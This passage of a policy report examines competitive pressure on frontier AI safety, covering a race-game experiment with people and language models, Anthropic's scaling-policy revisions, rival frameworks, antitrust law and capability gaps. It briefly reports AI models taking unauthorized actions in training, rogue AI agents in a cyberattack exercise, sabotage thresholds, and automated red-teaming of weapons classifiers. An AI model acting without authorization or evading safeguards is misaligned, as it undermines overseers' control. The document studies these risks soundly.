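The evidence is thinner for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. The figure in the last row of the table, which describes what happened after both players had been safe, was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. In the simple analysis, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this too could be chance. The rules also gave players who were behind a selfish reason to be careless,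 because they risked a setback only if they caught up, and unsafe moves paid more in the meantime. In a real race, a lagging company's model can fail or be misused even if the company never catches up.

Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later. Together, these factors still leave most choices unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's choices from the recent history of the race, the risk level and the round number. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight, far more than any other factor, but the classifier's balanced accuracy was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

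### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-company game, with each model playing both sides. They compared the records of 60 players per model with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4 nano at 54%.

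The models also differed in how they responded to private risk. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
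| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing unsafely in almost every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%. So some players, all of them AI models, did choose differently when they themselves stood to lose more from failure.

People varied far more from one another than any one model did from race to race. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, people appeared in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two. GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe about as often as people did, but that matching average can mislead, because its rival's last move carried only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people on average, yet its choices followed the rival's last move about as closely as people's did.

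Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano made the unsafe choice 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither shows the steady rise in danger that Armstrong and colleagues' model would usually predict as companies are added. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

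In these larger races, GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last, which resembles the falling-behind pattern. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model was unsafe more often when leading than when last, probably because unsafe moves are faster and the players that make the most of them tend to end up in front. This also makes it hard to tell from the human data how position affects behavior.

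The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company ever let AI agents make release decisions, its instructions to them could matter more than anything its rivals did, though a short game is weak evidence for that.

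It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the story around the game, but not the rules, shifted its choices by up to 34 percentage points. Researchers who want to know how a safety rule would affect people should be wary of testing it on language models instead just because the models are cheaper.

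### Role-played exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants take the roles of officials or executives and talk through a scenario. In the game Intelligence Rising, they play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. According to *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a project described on the Effective Altruism Forum, the facilitators reported, among other patterns, that races destabilize relations between the players and that governments are always catching up with the previous generation of AI. The project had AI agents play four frontier companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and its creators saw similar behavior.

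These lessons rest on what facilitators noticed across many sessions, and the game's designers decided in advance that there would be an AI race. Agreement between AI agents and human players adds little evidence, because the simulation's designers drew on the earlier findings.

Exercises run by the research organization RAND simulated crises rather than the race itself. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The researchers suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information.

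In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of a scenario in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. They considered it very important to find out quickly who was responsible and to build response capacity before a crisis.

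The exercises cannot measure how often careless behavior occurs or show what would have happened under a different rule. They are better at exposing practical obstacles that a simple game leaves out. In the two-company race, the computer shows every player exactly what the rival did, whereas in the European exercises even governments had to rely on the developer for that kind of information.

### How far the results apply to companies

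The online experiment differs greatly from a frontier developer's decision about a release. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more. They had no board to persuade and no investors threatening to leave, and they would never knowingly meet their rival again. It is hard to say whether these differences would make a developer more or less cautious than the participants. A board might insist on a delay that a lone player would not consider, while pressure from investors might make a developer fear falling behind far more than a participant would fear losing a £2 prize.

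The game also made the choice unusually clear by labeling one option "unsafe" and stating the exact risk. In a real company, an executive who skips a test can usually believe it was unnecessary.

The experiment differs most from frontier AI development in who bears the harm, because only the careless player lost earnings after a setback. Participants therefore had a selfish reason to consider all the harm a setback would cause, which frontier developers lack, yet they chose the unsafe option in 58% of decisions. However, people who will gamble with their own £2 may hesitate to endanger strangers, and the experiment did not test that.

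The direction of the response to a rival is probably the result that carries over best to real companies. In other repeated games, people often match the other player's last move, and executives watch their competitors closely. But the size of the effect in a game played for pennies doesn't tell us how large it would be in a company.

### Visible conduct and the cost of failure

In the experiment, raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to people's choices. Their rivals' conduct was the best available predictor of what they chose. These results give some reason to doubt that a company will take care without much supervision if an accident would ruin it, as some proposals for making developers safer assume.

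The setback resembled a disaster that might strike at the end, and only if the company won, so this result does not show that penalties in general fail. A fine for each unsafe move that a regulator detects would apply to losers as well as winners. In this game, a fine of more than 1.4 points would have removed the immediate gain from an unsafe move if it were certain to be imposed. Fernández Domingos and Han did not test fines, so their experiment did not test the deterrence condition from the formal models. Both registered risk levels were also high, so the results provide little evidence about a company that currently faces almost no private cost.

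If developers respond to what rivals do, each company that visibly complies with a safety requirement gives the others less reason to cut corners. But players who copy their rivals will copy careless ones too, so publishing every lapse could spread carelessness unless someone corrects the lapse quickly. The experiment did not test the effect of visibility, because every participant saw the rival's moves in every round. To test it, researchers would have to hide the moves from some pairs, or show them only after a delay, and then compare how often each group chose the unsafe option.

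They would also need to separate a rival's conduct from its progress, since the players' screens showed both. In the human data, the association with a rival's conduct is better supported than the one with its progress, which fits the case for publishing findings about precautions while keeping capability results confidential.

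## Company policies: promises that depend on capability and on rivals

Frontier developers began writing their own safety rules before any law required it. These rules usually take the form of if-then commitments, which promise that if a model reaches a given capability threshold, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. A company can therefore commit to expensive precautions without paying for them until the danger is close. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He wanted to push companies to build safeguards urgently, try out practices that laws could later adopt, and create agreement about the risks. He has since said that a voluntary pause in AI development was not one of his main goals, although many people read the resulting policies that way.

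Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and the revisions show how a strict promise changed as the company came to expect that rivals would not match it.

### The first two versions

Anthropic's original policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, to fill in as it learned more. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

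This looked like a unilateral commitment, one that a developer says it will keep whatever its rivals do. But every version contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it changed. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Under version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also promised to press the US government for action in that case.

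An ordinary competitor with weaker precautions could meet the second condition, and in a close race this might happen at almost any time. The pause was therefore conditional for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it, but the condition was in a footnote and many readers missed it.

Version 2 also relaxed the testing rules. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favored frequent tests over good ones. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was still far from the threshold. Anthropic's policy page lists small lapses from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic 2026). In May 2025, version 2.2 stopped requiring the third safety level to protect against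 theft by sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic activated that level the same month. The company gave a reason for each change, but each also altered a requirement that it would otherwise have had to meet.

The policy did produce safeguards. To meet the third level, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons, and it has kept them. Karnofsky, an insider, credits the policy with getting this done. The work needed many departments with other priorities, and he says a public commitment gave them a common reason to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

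### Version 3: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and then made smaller revisions. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and was still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026) examined it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. By then Anthropic was considering a further update, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

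Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes both.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the third-level protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
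| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can resist state-backed thieves |
| AI is widely relied on and could plausibly sabotage important work | Report on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
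| AI automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, and test models' alignment | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

The two columns nearly match in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. They differ most in the last row, where the company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but does not guarantee how safe the result will be. The right-hand column is Anthropic's own estimate of what would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, so the difference between the columns shows how much risk the company may accept if no one else acts.

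The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are "not hard commitments" but against which the company grades its progress. One goal was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, nearly three months early. The company had built an automated attacker and compared its findings with those of bounties run from April to September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, which is more than the old policy offered for its higher levels, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

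Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

### When the argument rests on marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a developer's model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. A company that argues from marginal risk may accept that the total danger is high, but it claims that its own model adds little to it.

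If a Risk Report relies even partly on such an argument while the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role", the report also needs approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The extra approval makes the argument harder to use casually. But the board can change the policy itself without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

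Whether the argument is sound depends on the kind of danger. For misuse, suppose that one company sells a model without filters, and that the yearly chance of someone using it for a biological attack is 2% (the numbers here are invented). If a second company removes its filters, the chance might rise only to 2.1%, because an attacker needs just one unfiltered model. The second company would be right that it adds little risk. But if five companies all remove their filters, each can make the same claim, and the public still faces a risk of about 2% that the five could have prevented by all keeping their filters.

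Loss of control works differently, because one company's accident does not make another's less likely. If each careless company has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, a second one raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, adding almost as much as it would alone. A rival's poor safeguards are therefore a weak excuse for a company to run its own AI agents carelessly, even where they are a fair reason to doubt the value of its weapons filters.

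The argument also depends on facts a company rarely has. Anthropic would have to know how well a rival's safeguards work in practice, and it has an incentive to judge them poor. If the rival reasons the same way, each company can use the other's lapse to help justify its own.

### Three promises about rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research.

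| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
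| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop, such a model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard, without necessarily delaying anything |

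None of these requires a delay when the race is close and at least one serious rival is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell whether that is so. This is probably the usual situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With gaps that small, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it had a safe lead.

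The second scenario most resembles the conditional pledges in the formal models, but Anthropic's bar for trusting its rivals is much higher. In the two-lab example, a 20% chance that the rival would be careful could be enough. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive or careless company releases it from the promise. The pledge therefore gives the other companies little reassurance.

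Karnofsky expects these clauses to have little effect, good or bad. He thinks they signal intentions, and that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He resisted making them stricter because companies know so little about each other's safeguards, or about models still in training. A promise to pause unless rivals prove they are safe could force a costly halt that no one thought useful. His argument is reasonable as long as no outside body can supply the missing evidence.

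The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases. In late November, the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, although none of the three scenarios clearly required it to.

### The case for dropping the pause

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it gave three reasons that reinforced one another: its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone.

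Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk illustrates the first. By 2025 its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution, then supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more capable models are available. The original plan had assumed that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, a developer may spend a long time unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous.

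Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is that the old policy created enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the abilities that defined the higher thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. If the company had declared that a model had reached one of those thresholds, it would have needed safeguards it had no realistic way of building in time, and so would have had to stop or slow down drastically. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

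He is defending his own decision, so his account needs outside support, and some exists. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research. It acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its determination relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. A company making such a judgment has an obvious reason to avoid the answer that carries a heavy penalty.

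Anthropic's next step also fits his argument. In November it told investors that it had met its revised threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Admitting this may have been easier because meeting the threshold no longer triggered a pause. But that also supports a less flattering reading, that a company can easily declare a threshold met when little depends on it. Faster progress alone could also explain the declaration, and the threshold had changed in the meantime.

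Anthropic's other main argument is the collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An executive likewise objected to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

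This argument assumes that Anthropic would lose its place near the frontier if it paused, and that its presence there makes the outcome safer. The first assumption is plausible for a pause of a year or more, but much less so for a pause of a few weeks. The second is hard to test and convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models. It also applies equally well to every future model, so it can't be used to decide when a danger would be serious enough to stop for.

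Karnofsky goes further than the policy and doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, where every player would prefer mutual restraint but each gains by defecting. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, only an enforced rule could restrain those companies. Conditional promises could not, because the companies do not want the restraint their rivals offer in return.

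### The case against

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3 at first but came to view it more favorably. They list three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and add new forms of disclosure. They prefer the third option and note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

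They still see losses, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and will probably attract less if it only publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway. An actual pause would also have been a believable warning to governments, because it would have hurt the company. Karnofsky replies that a pause during the ambiguous period would have looked like a false alarm and encouraged rivals. Neither side has much evidence about how governments and rivals would have reacted, because no leading developer had by then made a long, public halt for safety reasons.

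As a fourth option, Anthropic could have retained a limited promise, such as a delay of a fixed number of weeks whenever it could not make a strong argument for safety. That would have limited what Anthropic could lose by acting alone while still giving some warning. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, including minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

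In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made later coordination harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. In a second post, he called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time and nothing in it seems likely to bind the company.

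Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people too strong an impression of the old promise, but he objects to treating every loosening as dishonorable. He has a point that a company afraid to correct a bad rule will follow it badly. But Mowshowitz's objection holds even if the correction was wise. A conditional promise is valuable because of what others do when they believe it. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it ever had to pause because of it, so rivals and regulators have less reason to rely on the next one.

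Anthropic hoped in 2023 that rivals would imitate its policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Now that Anthropic has loosened its policy, they may copy that too. Williams and Freund worry that some companies will drop their promises to pause without adding the roadmaps and risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and that companies will then compete on their quality. Readers with time and expertise may be able to make these comparisons, but a promise to pause was easier for everyone else to check.

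Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It defends this by saying that no established organizations yet exist to do comprehensive outside reviews. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that regulation is the only real solution. Amodei has since moved in this direction, calling in his November essay for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

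### Clauses in other companies' policies

Other developers openly made their safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic did. The frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 all took into account what others did, in different ways.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition is useful because it stops two companies from taking turns weakening their safeguards below each other's. But the least careful developer still determines the minimum, and a company can meet the condition by being only slightly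 more protective.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that whether the company adopted the protocols itself might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company did not have to announce that it was relying on this condition, or show that a particular rival had fallen short. Anthropic's version 3 has a similar structure but gives more detail about what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do.

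Under its framework of early 2025, Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" in effect makes this threshold a marginal-risk test. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's model, Meta's model would not meet the threshold, and Meta would not need to invoke an exception to continue development.

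These clauses predate Anthropic's rewrite by about a year, so the rewrite cannot have caused them. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came even earlier and may have served as a precedent. The differences between the clauses matter for anyone turning such policies into law, because OpenAI's clause leaves a public record that a regulator could check when the company uses it. A comparison hidden inside a definition leaves no such record, so an outsider might never learn that a rival's conduct had determined the outcome.

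### What competition law allows

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by agreeing on common standards, but competition law limits how far they can go. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. A policy that one company adopts alone is not an agreement, even if it promises to match what rivals visibly do, but the law may apply once companies exchange promises.

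A joint method for testing models, or a shared list of newly found weaknesses, is relatively easy to defend under antitrust law because the companies still compete on everything else. An agreement to delay releases or slow down training is much riskier because it limits what the companies sell, as a cartel does.

Good intentions are not a sufficient defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favor of it. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

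Competition law can also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI developers that capped safeguards would deserve the same treatment, but one that set a minimum and left each company free to do more would be easier to justify.

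Companies can reduce antitrust uncertainty under existing law by asking the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The letter does not stop private parties or state governments from suing. A statutory exemption would be firmer, and Congress has passed limited ones before. In 2004 it protected organizations that write technical standards, but not their member companies, from triple damages if the organizations register their activities. In 2015 it allowed companies to share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. During the pandemic in 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under government supervision, with a defense against antitrust claims.

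The last of these is the closest model for an agreement on delays, because a public body took part and the arrangement was limited in purpose and duration. An exemption for AI would need similar limits. Without them, the largest developers could use it to agree on standards that smaller rivals cannot afford, or on a minimum low enough to cost them nothing. A public body would have to attend the discussions and understand them well enough to notice this, which again requires regulatory capacity. If the government imposed the common standard by law instead, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

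## The record: how close the race is and what developers did under pressure

One of Anthropic's promises to delay applies only while the company has a clear lead, and OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival has already released. How often these conditions hold depends on how far apart developers are, which several groups now measure.

### Gaps among the leading companies

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

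In late October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the closest Google had come to the top since February. Epoch's newsletter of November 11 put GPT-6 Astra at 169, so Google was about three points, or two to three months, behind.

All three companies then released new flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to November 9, the first of three new Gemini models to November 10 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Both topped the index when Hong tested them on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The new record left Gemini 4 Argon eight points behind, or almost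 seven months at the usual rate. Less than three weeks earlier, it had been three points behind. Google's November models may have closed some of that gap.

Leads of two or three points are also no larger than Epoch's own revisions. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported earlier scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which Epoch later put at 169 and 166. On a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found the leading models tied at 62 points unless Fable 5.2 ran at its highest setting. A regulator could hardly use figures this unstable to confirm a company's claim to a clear lead.

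### Chinese and open-weight models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each major release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

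Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch has compared Chinese with American models since 2023, and open with closed models since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how far Chinese open-weight models lag, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis made after January 2025, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

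| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model and best closed model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) and best closed model, same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
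| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4–14 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese open-weight models and closed models, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

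The last two rows suggest that public tests make trailing developers look closer than they are, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Points convert only roughly into months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be nearly seven months, but Epoch measured four, probably because the best score rises in jumps. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, but that percentage can't be converted into time.

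All these comparisons use public releases. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. For that reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate.

The gap between open and closed models limits how long a safeguard can help prevent misuse. If a closed model refuses to assist with a cyberattack, an attacker may be able to download an equally capable model about half a year later and remove its safeguards. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI predicted that open-source models would soon be able to find and exploit security weaknesses as its own models had. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix their systems. The gap matters much less for loss of control inside a company, where the danger comes from that company's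 own most capable model.

### Chip controls and Chinese rules

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power, IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). That leaves six or seven months, close to the gap Epoch observes, though evidence on distillation is scarce.

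The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much time safety work would take from a developer. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if capability rises by a constant amount with each doubling, one doubling is worth a little over three months. An American developer that gave up a quarter of its computing power for safety work would then lose about six weeks.

Tighter chip controls could widen the gap. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centers entirely.

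ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone with less risk to its lead than many people assume. If American companies held finished models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. The argument is reasonable for a delay of weeks or a few months. It weakens if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, because Chinese progress would then depend less on American releases. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its countermeasures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

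Chip controls affect how fast a Chinese developer can move, but they don't make it more careful. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The assessments focus on forbidden political content, discrimination and similar harms. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is nonbinding guidance. Chinese officials can therefore hold back releases, a power that American federal law does not provide, but they have used it mainly for purposes other than reducing those risks.

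### Testing and safety documents in 2024 and 2025

Most early evidence of pressure on safety work came from employees and journalists. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported complaints from OpenAI staff that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 with an "experimental" label and published the model's safety document about three weeks later.

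In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth safety level, including the test results that would warn that a model was approaching it, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had not finished all of this work when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original promise.

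Competition could explain all four cases, but so could ordinary bad planning. Shorter testing is not always worse, since companies had automated much of it by 2025. The late documents are clearer lapses, because the public was using the models before outsiders could check how they had been tested.

At least one decision went in the other direction. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, for the second time that summer, to run more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* noted that Google, Anthropic and xAI were all investing heavily at the time. OpenAI released the model less than a month later. It had a particular reason to be careful, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

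### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, developers had begun to interrupt training itself. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In this late stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own policy.

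OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from tightening its research environments. It estimated that new monitoring added 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, from the business site PYMNTS, contrasted this with Meta, which it described as speeding up. According to the news agency Report (2026), which summarized an Axios story, Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments that month after its models took unauthorized actions, then restarted most of the training once it had strengthened monitoring and isolation.

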